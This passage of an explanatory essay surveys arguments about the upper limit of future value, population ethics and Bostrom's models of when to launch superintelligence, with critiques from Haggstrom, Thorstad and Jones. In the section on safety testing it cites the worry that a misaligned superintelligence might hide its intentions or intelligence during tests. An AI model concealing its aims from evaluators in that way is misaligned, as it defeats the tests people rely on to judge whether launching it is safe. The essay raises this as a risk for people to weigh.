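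Many people probably have a mixture of aims. Suppose a woman values her own comfort logarithmically and other people's lives linearly, but gives the linear part a weight of only one billionth. With a hundred times today's resources, her comfort counts for 4.6 and the linear part for almost nothing. With 10²⁰ times as much as today, her comfort counts for 46 and the linear part for 100 billion. In a rich enough world, even a slight concern for others could determine nearly all her choices.

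### Could attainable value be infinite?

Manheim and Sandberg (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that value must be finite if present physics is roughly right. The expansion of space limits how much matter anyone can reach, and none of it will last forever. A finite region can also hold only a finite amount of information, about 8 × 10¹²¹ bits for the reachable universe by one standard bound. The future could therefore go in only a finite number of ways, and if someone ranked them all, the best would be a finite number of steps above the worst.

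A ranking doesn't show how much more valuable one thing is than another, and some people consider some things infinitely more valuable than others. Sandberg and Manheim argue that a large finite value would lead to the same choices. Suppose that no number of bananas would persuade you to give up a human life. The Milky Way contains enough matter for only about 2 × 10⁴³ bananas, so if you valued a life at one banana more than that, you would still never make the trade. The method also works for a longer list of goods. The paper's general formula makes some of the values slightly too small, but this is easy to correct. If there can be at most M of anything, each good must be worth M + 1 times the next one down.

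If you refused to accept any chance of a death, however small, in return for more bananas, no finite number could represent your choices. Sandberg and Manheim reply that some probabilities are too small to matter to any decision. In their example, Robert gives up a guaranteed dollar for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of $100 billion. If he thinks winning is that unlikely, no bank statement or newspaper could convince him he had won, because fraud or delusion would always be more likely. They find it absurd to choose an outcome you could never believe had happened. This is the weakest part of their argument, because people do care about things they can never confirm, such as how their grandchildren will fare after they themselves have died.

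Current physics could also be wrong. A commenter on *The Upper Limit of Value*, a forum post about the paper, thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that it is wrong in a way that allows infinities. Even a 0.1% chance of infinite value has infinite expected value, which would outweigh every finite consideration. Sandberg and Manheim admit that they cannot refute this. They point out that new theories have more often tightened physical limits than removed them, as relativity did by setting a maximum speed. They also argue that maximising expected value makes most sense for gambles that people can repeat or hedge, which is impossible with the laws of physics. This is a reasonable way to stop a remote possibility from deciding everything, but it means giving up simple expected value in the case where it causes trouble.

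An infinite universe beyond our reach would not change the conclusion that attainable value is finite, because none of our decisions could affect it. Some philosophers think that more than the causal effects of a decision matter, and they could still find infinite value there.

A finite ceiling on value rules out endless compound growth, as do the limits on energy and computing described earlier. If all the matter in the Milky Way were worth as much as plutonium, about $5 a milligram, growing from humanity's present wealth to that total over 100,000 years would mean an average return of less than 0.1% a year. The ceiling doesn't show which of the three functions is right, because linear value is also finite when resources are.

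### Minds that gain more, or suffer more

Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ is a count of human-like lives, but digital minds might get much more value than people do from the same resources. Carl Shulman and Bostrom explore this possibility in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). People could copy such minds as easily as they could copy Hanson's emulations, and a mind that ran a thousand times as fast as a brain would have a thousand years of experience every calendar year. Its designers could also give it a cheerful temperament, tastes that take few resources to satisfy, and perhaps pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce.

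Shulman and Bostrom call such minds super-beneficiaries. They resemble Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gets so much more happiness from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. If value is proportional to the resources super-beneficiaries receive, this is 99.99% as good as giving them everything. For humans, it might be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because 0.01% of such an economy would make them far richer than they are now.

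The same features could produce suffering on an equally vast scale. A miserable digital mind could be copied as easily as a happy one and run just as fast. This could happen without any cruelty, if owners treated digital minds as ordinary software and never asked how they felt. If one in a billion of Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ lives were miserable, there would be 10⁴⁹ miserable lives.

Whether the future as a whole would still be good depends on how heavily suffering is weighed against happiness. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, tentatively gives bad things such as suffering 4 to 10 times the weight of comparable good things. At a weight of ten, the bad in a population outweighs the good if more than one life in eleven is as bad as the others are good. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would reject the whole future even if only one life in a billion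 contained it.

### Surviving and flourishing

*Better Futures* is a series of essays from Forethought, two of which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse. It asks how close to the ceiling a civilisation would come if it avoided extinction and similar disasters. In its basic model,

expected value = chance of survival × value achieved given survival

Extinction has a value of 0. A "best feasible" future, better than 99.99% of the ways things might go, has a value of 1.

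Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving world would on average achieve 10% of the best feasible value. MacAskill says these numbers are close to his own views. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible value. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving world as good as possible, without changing the risk, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising the average value of surviving worlds from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

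The comparison measures the size of each problem but not how hard it is to solve. People know much more about guarding a laboratory against theft than about improving the values of a civilisation a million years from now. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, and concludes only that improving surviving worlds is about as important as making survival more likely.

The 10% estimate is also counterintuitive. If you value a future at 10% of the best feasible one, you would give it up for an 11% chance of the best and an 89% chance of extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and almost no animal suffering. Most people would surely keep that world rather than take the gamble. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their view is not intuitively obvious, so they need good reasons why such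 a pleasant world could fall so far short.

### How a wonderful world could fall short

Their first reason is that a society can make a huge moral mistake without noticing. Many people in past societies saw nothing wrong with slavery. The people of a common-sense utopia might treat digital minds badly or believe in the wrong account of well-being. They might also settle only one solar system when they could have filled billions of galaxies, and nobody would complain, because the people who missed out on life would never have existed.

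One such mistake could remove much of a future's value if that value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Someone with a good job, close friends and severe chronic pain may have a much worse life than someone who is merely doing well in every respect. In the essays' simplest model, five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. A future better than 99.9% of the others scores 0.48. One better than three quarters of them looks like a success but scores only 0.034, about 7% as much.

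*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a published critique, objects that this model leaves out futures worse than extinction. This is a serious omission, given how much digital minds might suffer. Allowing negative factors would not fix it, because multiplying two negative factors would give a good future. The model would need to count good and bad things separately.

The simple model does not support the critique's further claim that, with hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth only 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one, a ratio that would make flourishing astronomically more important than survival. With 66 factors, the average product falls to about 10⁻²⁰, but the value of the best feasible future also falls, to about 10⁻¹⁷. The average future is then worth a few thousandths of the best one, which is low but far from negligible.

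A future could achieve a tiny fraction of the best attainable value and still contain an enormous amount of it. A contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argues that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one need not be barren. Our own world without its suffering might be worth no more than that.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most bounded views of value set a harder target than the one in the table, where a hundredfold rise in resources already gives 99% of the gain. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small change, a curve is almost a straight line, so the view has nearly the same implications as a linear one.

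If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how the view counts bad things. Suppose it sets equal but separate limits on total good and total bad, and that a single happy solar system gets more than halfway to the limit on good. By the same reasoning, a single miserable solar system gets more than halfway to the limit on bad. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars could then lose more than half its value because of misery around one of them. A view that subtracts bad from good before applying the limit avoids this. But if good and bad were exactly balanced across millions of galaxies, that view would imply that adding one happy solar system turns a future no better than extinction into a great one.

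These arguments show that few simple formulas for ranking futures make a great future easy to reach. They are less convincing to someone who doesn't believe that a single formula can rank every possible future, an assumption that MacAskill and Moorhouse admit is substantial.

### Would people aim for the best?

People could still reach a narrow target if they aimed at it. Very few ways of arranging metal produce something that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers search for those few. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether future people would search for the best future in the same way.

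Nearly everyone wants better health and less poverty, and many countries have come to share democratic values. But health helps with almost any goal, so agreement about it is weak evidence of what people ultimately want. With mature technology, someone who values only pleasure might want to fill a galaxy with blissful minds that do nothing, while someone who values achievement would consider that galaxy wasted.

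Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and find arguments that people have missed, but they might have little effect on what people choose to do. For example, if you were buying your partner a birthday present and suspected that you would give the money to strangers after a thousand years of moral reflection, you would probably still buy the present. People might also ask only for advice that took their religion or country's interests for granted.

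Wealth is another reason for hope, since people might become like the woman whose faint concern for others came to dominate once she was rich enough. The evidence so far is discouraging. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of what they would earn from a 5% return. Some selfish wishes also have no natural limit, such as wanting to own more galaxies than one's neighbour.

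MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even if there is an objectively correct morality, it may seem so alien that people refuse to follow it. If there isn't one, they see little reason for people who start from different values to end up with the same ones.

They think a great future is most likely to come about if some people have the right aims and trade with the rest. A group that wanted the Milky Way left wild could agree to let another group fill distant galaxies with happy minds, and both could get most of what they wanted. Such trades work best when the groups care about different things, and they could fail if someone threatened to create whatever the others most hated. MacAskill once put the expected value of a surviving future at less than 1% of its potential, but these arguments led him to raise the figure to between 5% and 10%.

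### Thorstad's objections

If value grows in proportion to the number of lives, tiny changes in extinction risk look enormously important. If 10³⁵ lives are at stake, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ is worth 10¹⁵ lives, more than 100,000 times the present population. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that such calculations leave out later dangers, since humanity must also survive every century in between for those lives to exist.

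In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he starts with a simple model. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the risk of extinction in each century is r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) ÷ r

If people remove a share f of this century's risk and later risks stay the same, the expected value of the future rises by f × v, where v is the value of one century. With a 20% risk per century, the expected value is four centuries' worth, and removing this century's risk completely raises it to five. The gain can never exceed one century's worth of value, whatever the risk per century.

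The usual reply is that humanity is in an unusually dangerous "time of perils" and will be much safer afterwards. Superintelligence might help prevent wars and pandemics, for example. Suppose the risk fell to one in ten million per century from next century onwards. If humanity survived this century, it would then last about ten million more centuries on average, so removing a 20% risk now would be worth about two million centuries.

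Thorstad doubts that there is enough evidence for such a steep and lasting fall. Even at a risk of one in a million per century, humanity would have only about a one in 20,000 chance of lasting the billion years that Bostrom's 10³⁵ estimate assumes. But on the linear function, if the chance of that ten-million-century future were only 1%, removing today's risk would still be worth about 20,000 centuries. Thorstad's objection therefore makes the estimates much smaller, but they become ordinary in size only if lasting safety is extremely unlikely.

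Later centuries might also be worth more than this one. If value grew with the cube of time, as the volume of settled space might, and every century carried a 20% risk, removing that risk for one century would be worth about 600 times as much as the present century. This is still far below the astronomical estimates.

In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), Thorstad adds that such estimates often assume humanity will have as many descendants as its resources allow. In most rich countries, people now have too few children to replace themselves, and a civilisation could own a galaxy and leave it nearly empty. One reply is that groups who want many descendants would eventually outnumber the rest, especially if they could copy digital minds. But that would happen only if nobody stopped them, so Bostrom's figures are better read as estimates of what the available resources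 could support than as population forecasts.

### Does another happy life make the world better?

The 10³⁵ and 10⁵⁸ estimates matter most to people who think it is good to create happy lives. Population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, includes several rival views on whether it is. One such comparison is between a small world, where 10 billion people each have a well-being of 100, and a large one, where 10³⁵ people each have a well-being of 1, meaning their lives are only just worth living.

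| View | Small world | Large world | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total: add up everyone's well-being | 10¹² | 10³⁵ | Large |
| Average: divide the total by the number of people | 100 | 1 | Small |
| Critical level: count only well-being above 2, and subtract any shortfall | 9.8 × 10¹¹ | −10³⁵ | Small |

Many people find it absurd to prefer the large world, and Derek Parfit called this implication of the total view the Repugnant Conclusion. The critical-level view avoids it, but implies that 10³⁵ lives would be a disaster even though the people living them are glad to be alive. It could also imply that a happy digital mind is a loss if its life is very short. Some philosophers prefer a variable-value view, which combines total and average well-being, so that extra people typically add less value once a population is large.

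The disagreement shrinks if everybody in the large world also has a well-being of 100. The large world is then 10²⁵ times as good as the small one on the total and critical-level views, and equally good on the average view.

On a person-affecting view that counts only people who already exist, the 10³⁵ future lives add nothing, so the ceiling depends on how much longer and better about eight billion lives could become. Some people also think that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is neutral. On their view, populating another galaxy could make the future worse but not better.

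Someone who is unsure which view is right might average them, but the average depends on how the scales are matched. One way to match them is to set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, the common-sense utopia is then worth 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. If the three views are equally likely to be right, the average is 0.53, and the linear view has hardly any influence on whether that utopia seems good enough.

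MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this way of matching the scales. They think it absurd that a moral view should lose nearly all its influence because astronomers discovered more galaxies. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the linear view, this made the best feasible future vastly better, so fixing that future's value at 1 would have cut the weight of every familiar benefit to less than a billionth of what it had been. The methods MacAskill and Moorhouse find more plausible give the linear view more weight in choices between good futures, but they caution that no method of comparison is secure.

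## Is it more important to get the benefits soon or to get them safely?

If the ceiling on attainable value is very high, every year that humanity spends far below it looks like an enormous loss. Bostrom calculated that loss in *Astronomical Waste*, but concluded that people who want to maximize total well-being should accept a delay of even millions of years if it makes success slightly more likely. When he later asked what would be best for people alive today, he found that the best delay was usually a few years at most.

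### Ten trillion lives a second

The 2003 calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and, by Bostrom's rough count, 10¹³ stars. He leaves out more distant galaxies because other civilisations are more likely to have settled some of them before we could arrive. If each star supported ten billion people who each lived for a century, a century's delay would lose 10²³ lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is

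10²³ ÷ (3 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10¹³ lives a second

or more than ten trillion. Digital minds would make it far larger. If computers around each star performed 10⁴² operations a second, and a human mind needed 10¹⁷, each star could run 10²⁵ minds. Bostrom puts the loss in that case at about 10²⁹ lives a second.

On these figures, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity, which sounds like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom rejects that conclusion because the resources will last for billions of years. Suppose they last one billion and produce value at a steady rate. A delay of D years then loses D ÷ 10⁹ of the total. Raising the chance of ever using them by one percentage point gains 1% of the total. The two are equal when

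D = 0.01 × 10⁹ = 10 million years

Bostrom therefore considers a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one part in a billion. Ord's comparison with the yearly loss of reachable galaxies gives a similarly tiny figure. Nobody can delay AI for millions of years, so anyone who accepts this reasoning should nearly always choose safety over speed. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on "astronomical waste", many writers now use the phrase for the loss from never settling space at all.

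The argument works only if lives in the distant future count in full. If a good life were worth 3% less for every year it lay in the future, cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify only about four months of delay. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting in moral questions, because it makes a death a few centuries from now count for almost nothing.

Bostrom was less definite on the person-affecting view. If nobody then alive would live to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. That would be a terrible disaster, but roughly as bad as world poverty or disease, so preventing it would not override everything else. However, he thought it overconfident to put the chance that some living people would benefit from space settlement below 1%. Those people might gain so much that even a small chance mattered a great deal, but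 they would have to live until the technology arrived.

### Forty years or 1,400

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Nick Bostrom replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as critics often do, because surgery may kill the patient but could also cure a disease that would otherwise kill them.

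His simplest model allows only two choices, which are to launch superintelligence now or never to launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. That is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus its median age of a little over 30. A successful launch raises this to 1,400 years, the figure he derived from young adults' death rates. A failed launch kills everyone immediately. If the chance of failure is x, launching raises average life expectancy when

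(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If medicine could add only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The model can also give a year of life after launch a higher quality than a year now. The limit then becomes

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

where q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after launch, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates. It gives the following limits.

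| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 200 years | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The limits would stay high even if the treatment raised life expectancy to 200 years instead of 1,400, which would give a limit of 80%. They also depend on how many people get the treatment. If only a tenth of the survivors got it and the rest still had 40 years, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the limit would be 77%, but nine in ten survivors would have risked their lives without gaining any extra years.

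### How long is it worth waiting?

A patient can postpone surgery until the surgeon has had more practice. Similarly, society could delay superintelligence while researchers make it safer, although some people would die in the meantime.

A simplified example ignores the value of the years before launch and asks only how likely a person is to be alive at the launch and then survive it. Suppose 2.5% of people die each year, or one in 40. The risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and declines continuously at a rate of 30% a year, which leaves it about 26% lower after each full year. After t years, a person's chance of reaching and surviving the launch is

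e^(−0.025t) × (1 − 0.2 × e^(−0.3t))

| Wait | Chance of living until launch | Risk of catastrophe at launch | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20% | 80.0% |
| 1 year | 97.5% | 14.8% | 83.1% |
| 3.2 years | 92.3% | 7.7% | 85.2% |
| 5 years | 88.2% | 4.5% | 84.3% |
| 10 years | 77.9% | 1.0% | 77.1% |

Waiting helps as long as safety research saves more lives than ordinary causes take. The two effects balance when the remaining risk equals the death rate divided by the sum of the death rate and the rate of safety progress. Here that is 0.025 ÷ 0.325, or 7.7%, and the risk takes about 3.2 years to fall that far. Waiting ten years is worse than launching immediately, even though it would almost eliminate the risk of catastrophe, because 22% of people would die first. Any wait between two and five years gives a result within one percentage point of the best.

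Bostrom also counts the years people live before launch. His best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln(p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁))

where p₀ is the initial risk and r is the continuous rate at which it falls. If the result is negative, people should launch immediately. In the example, the full formula gives 3.3 years instead of 3.2. The next table applies it to other cases, with safety progress expressed as the fall in risk over a full year.

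| Initial risk | Falls 1% a year | Falls 5% | Falls 10% | Falls 30% | Falls 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 3.2 years | 15 months |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 9 years | 6 years | 20 months |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 7 years | 23 months |

Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety research is useful but not quick. If research is very fast, it needs little time, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little while people continue to die. Even the best wait can leave a great deal of danger. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 5% of its current value each year, the best wait is about nine years, and launching superintelligence then still has a 32% chance of killing everyone.

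### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes the assumptions about what people value. Some people care less about a year of life simply because it is further away. This makes most of the 1,400 years less valuable to them, so it usually favours a longer wait. If life would be much better after launch, people have more to gain from launching soon. People may also value extra years less when they already expect many, which makes them more cautious about risking the years they have.

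These effects partly cancel. The table starts with the 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, and adds one assumption per row, using the paper's middle values.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life only | 9 years | 32% |
| Also discount future years by 3% a year | 15 years | 23% |
| Also make life twice as good after launch | 6 years | 37% |
| Also value each extra year of life less | 9 years | 31% |

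Making life after launch even better has a limited effect. In this case, even an infinitely good life would not justify an immediate launch if the initial risk were above 52%, because waiting would improve people's chance of reaching that life. Discounting can also have the opposite of its usual effect, because impatient people want life after launch to start sooner if it is far better than life now.

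The averages combine people whose interests conflict. In the simplified example, somebody with ten years left to live should want an immediate launch at a 20% risk, while somebody with 60 years left should want to wait about four and a half years. Bostrom argues that policies that give extra weight to the badly off should generally favour an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and more to gain.

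He considers the objection that 70 years is a full life and more years add little. On that view, older people have little to gain and the young could lose the years they are due, so the best launch date would be much later. He thinks this view appeals to people because old age now often brings pain and loneliness, which rejuvenation would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that many old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that they would risk everyone else's life to do so.

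### Fast to the harbour, slow to dock

The analysis so far has assumed that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom expects safety research to go much faster once developers have a system they could launch, because researchers could test it and use it in their work. He imagines very fast progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about a year, slower progress for several years and very little after that.

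Suppose a system is ready and its risk is 20%. Three months of progress, at a rate that would remove 90% of the risk in a year, cuts it to 11%. Another year of work halves it to 5.6%. After that, the risk falls by only 5% of its remaining level each year. Waiting one more year would lower it by about 0.3 percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year. The best pause in this example therefore lasts 15 months, until the fast progress ends.

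The same assumption is also a reason to reach that stage quickly. If the risk falls by 5% a year before the system exists, one more year of preparation cuts a 20% risk to 19%. By the end of the pause, the benefit of that extra year has shrunk from one percentage point to about 0.3. Bostrom summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he lets the decision-maker choose both the speed of development and the length of the pause, the best choice is often to speed up development and then pause.

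Bostrom also considers a model with safety tests, in which nobody knows a new system's risk, which is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk. The average risk is 50% before any test. An immediate test would lower that estimate to about 20% if the system passed and raise it to about 80% if it failed. Researchers would repeat the test each time they had cut the risk by another fifth. The best plan is then to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. But a system that is 10% likely to cause catastrophe passes nearly as often as one that is 1% likely to, so passing a few tests is weak evidence that a launch is safe.

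The strategy depends heavily on the rapid progress Bostrom expects at the end, which he assumes but does not demonstrate. A dangerous system could also behave well during the tests. Haggstrom, discussing a different claim by Dario Amodei, warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its intentions or its intelligence. If so, the last months of research could make people more confident without making the system much safer, and rushing to reach that stage would have been a mistake.

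The best length for a pause also depends on conditions outside the laboratory. Bostrom thinks systems just short of superintelligence could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people develop biological weapons. That danger would favour a shorter pause. A medical breakthrough would be a reason to wait longer. If ordinary medicine reduced age-related decline by 90% within five years, people could wait 50 years for safer AI at about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years now.

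Critics reply that Bostrom treats this breakthrough as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. That is a serious omission because better treatments for ageing could give people some of the benefit of superintelligence without the risk. Others suggest preserving people's brains until medicine can revive them. Bostrom answers that medical progress on ageing has been slow, and that hardly anyone has chosen to be preserved even though the methods may already work. He agrees that progress in either field would justify waiting longer.

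### One person's clock and humanity's

If superintelligence is delayed, an individual might die before it arrives. For humanity as a whole, the main danger of waiting is extinction from something else, such as a war or an engineered disease that superintelligence could have prevented. In Damon Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom summarises, it is best to wait until the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a successful launch falls to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

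The rule has the same form as the simplified example, with the yearly extinction risk in place of the yearly death rate. If the extinction risk is 0.1% a year, the best wait rises from 3.2 years to almost 14, and the risk at launch falls from 7.7% to 0.3%. The difference is much larger if safety research is slow. If launching now carries a 20% risk, and that risk declines at 1% a year, an individual who cares only about living as long as possible should want to launch immediately, while humanity should wait 79 years under Binder's rule.

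Who decides therefore matters. A leader who cares mainly about their own survival, or that of people now alive, would accept a risk many times higher than someone trying to protect all future generations would. Binder's rule also gives a reason for some urgency on the impersonal view, because the best wait in the first example would fall to about six years if other dangers rose to 1% a year.

### Riches and longer lives

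Economists have asked a related question about faster growth. In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), which Jones first circulated as a working paper in 2023, AI raises consumption by 10% for every year that people use it, but each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction. They should stop when

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so the left side is now about 6, while the right side is 10. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and the benefit of further consumption falls.

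How long people should use AI depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption diminishes. If the value of consumption is logarithmic, as in one of the functions in the last section, they should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefits diminish faster and have an upper limit, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they should never start in either case. Jones says he made up the risk figures to show how the choice works.

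In a second model, the danger is a single gamble taken when people adopt AI. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, and a γ of 1 is the logarithmic case. In the model, consumption without AI grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives of 200 years | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives of 200 years |
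|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people who are already comfortable gain little from it. Longer life justifies a much larger risk. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", since both concern how long people live. This supports Bostrom's emphasis on medicine. The case for taking a large risk to get cheap goods is weak unless extra consumption stays valuable however rich people become.

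In Jones's model, people who care more about the distant future should accept less risk if AI brings only wealth. If AI also doubles lifespans, the risk they should accept can rise above 90%, because every later generation would benefit from longer lives. *Astronomical Waste* reached the opposite conclusion for people who care about the future because it allowed them to wait, whereas in Jones's model they must choose between AI now and shorter lives for ever. If later generations could get the same medicine from a safer system, or without AI, there would be little reason to accept such a large risk.

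Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by allowing growth to continue without AI and letting people pause to improve safety. Ordinary growth makes AI less worth the risk. In Houlden's examples, AI would raise growth to 30% a year, and a six-month pause would cut the yearly risk of using it by 5% or 10%. The pause raises welfare by up to about 3% in some cases, but in most of them the delay in growth lowers welfare by more than the added safety raises it. Houlden later reported an error in a separate calculation of the best length of pause. After the correction, pausing is better in some cases where the original result was not to pause.

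Spending more on safety could also reduce the risk without as much delay. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones calculates that Americans would each be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% chance of death. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing. A person-affecting view can therefore support both much more safety research and an early launch.

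### A patient who never agreed

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. Surgeons normally ask patients before they operate, and he argues that a company launching superintelligence would be operating on everyone. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

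A defender of an early launch could answer that nobody consented to ageing either, and that a majority vote to wait would condemn some people to die. But people who die of old age have not been killed by a company's decision, and other people go on living. A failed launch would leave nobody to correct the mistake. Bostrom's results strengthen the objection because they show that the old and the young can have opposite interests, and a calculation of average life expectancy cannot show who has the right to decide between them.

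Critics also dispute whether life expectancy is the right thing to maximise. They argue that people want their children to have good lives, humanity to continue and the world to remain one they understand. Haggstrom doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He considers it paternalistic to tell them they would choose differently if they understood their real interests.

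Bostrom says that grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one to save their parents, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. That answers the point about living relatives, but leaves out people's hopes for generations not yet born.

His allowance for caution may also be too small. He acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss between dying now and doubling their remaining years. Yet at the middle level of caution in his models, a person would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, and a 93% chance to go from 40 remaining years to 1,400. He takes that level from studies of how people value health and length of life, which may not apply to gambles this large, particularly when everyone else dies if the gamble fails.

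A little concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people trying to maximise their own life expectancy would wait nine years and launch at a 32% risk. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy to protect later generations, they could wait almost 22 years, and the risk would fall to 16%.

Under the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is also no worse than killing 97% of people by lottery. Most people would consider the lottery monstrous, but it would leave millions of survivors to rebuild. If the lottery is unacceptable, the critics argue, then the gamble must be too. Bostrom replies that the 97% figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and does not make that risk acceptable. He adds that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress,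 and that the lottery would create an extreme inequality between the dead and the survivors. This is a good reason to treat the 97% as a result of the arithmetic and not as a policy standard.

Death may not be the worst outcome. A small group could use superintelligence to dominate everybody else for centuries, or a misaligned system could keep people alive in misery. If failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the highest acceptable chance of failure in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 49%. Bostrom points out that some misaligned systems might not kill everyone, so the acceptable chance of misalignment could be higher than the acceptable chance of extinction. This holds only if the survivors' lives would be worth living.

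### A licence to rush?

Haggstrom fears that policymakers and AI companies will use the paper to justify racing ahead. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey" defence, in which someone promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from one particular view of ethics. He also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leave the impersonal one for later.

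Bostrom has replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He treats it as one part of a more complicated ethical position, and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies, as his earlier papers did for the impersonal view. He also argues that governments care far more about their present citizens than about people who might live in future millennia. His critics answer that governments still make some plans for future people, such as rules for storing nuclear waste, and that caring less about those people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

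Bostrom says that the paper's analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy. Nobody can just choose a launch date, and attempts to control it can go wrong. He warns that a pause might be wasted if it comes too early, or might push development into military programmes or less careful countries. A short pause could also become permanent. He compares this to a swimmer who never gets into cold water because each delay seems sensible at the time.

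The paper does not estimate how likely these problems are, so its warnings do not establish that a pause would do more harm than good. A race to build superintelligence could also make the final pause impossible. Bostrom notes that the leading developer appears to be only a few months ahead, so a company that stopped alone for 15 months would probably lose its lead. He advises developing superintelligence quickly and slowing down at the end, and companies that race without an agreement to slow down would be following only half of that advice.

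## How should policy change if the potential gains are this large?

Bostrom and colleagues argue that a government expecting superintelligence should care more than usual about rapid progress, AI safety, the ability to stop a global catastrophe and an orderly transition. They also want everybody to get a share of the gains. They don't propose particular laws, leaving others to turn these aims into policies that suit a given country or company.

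### Four aims

The case for quick, or "expeditious", progress follows directly from the high ceiling on attainable value. Expeditious progress means having a high probability of eventually building safe superintelligence and using it to create new wealth, while also getting useful products to people soon.

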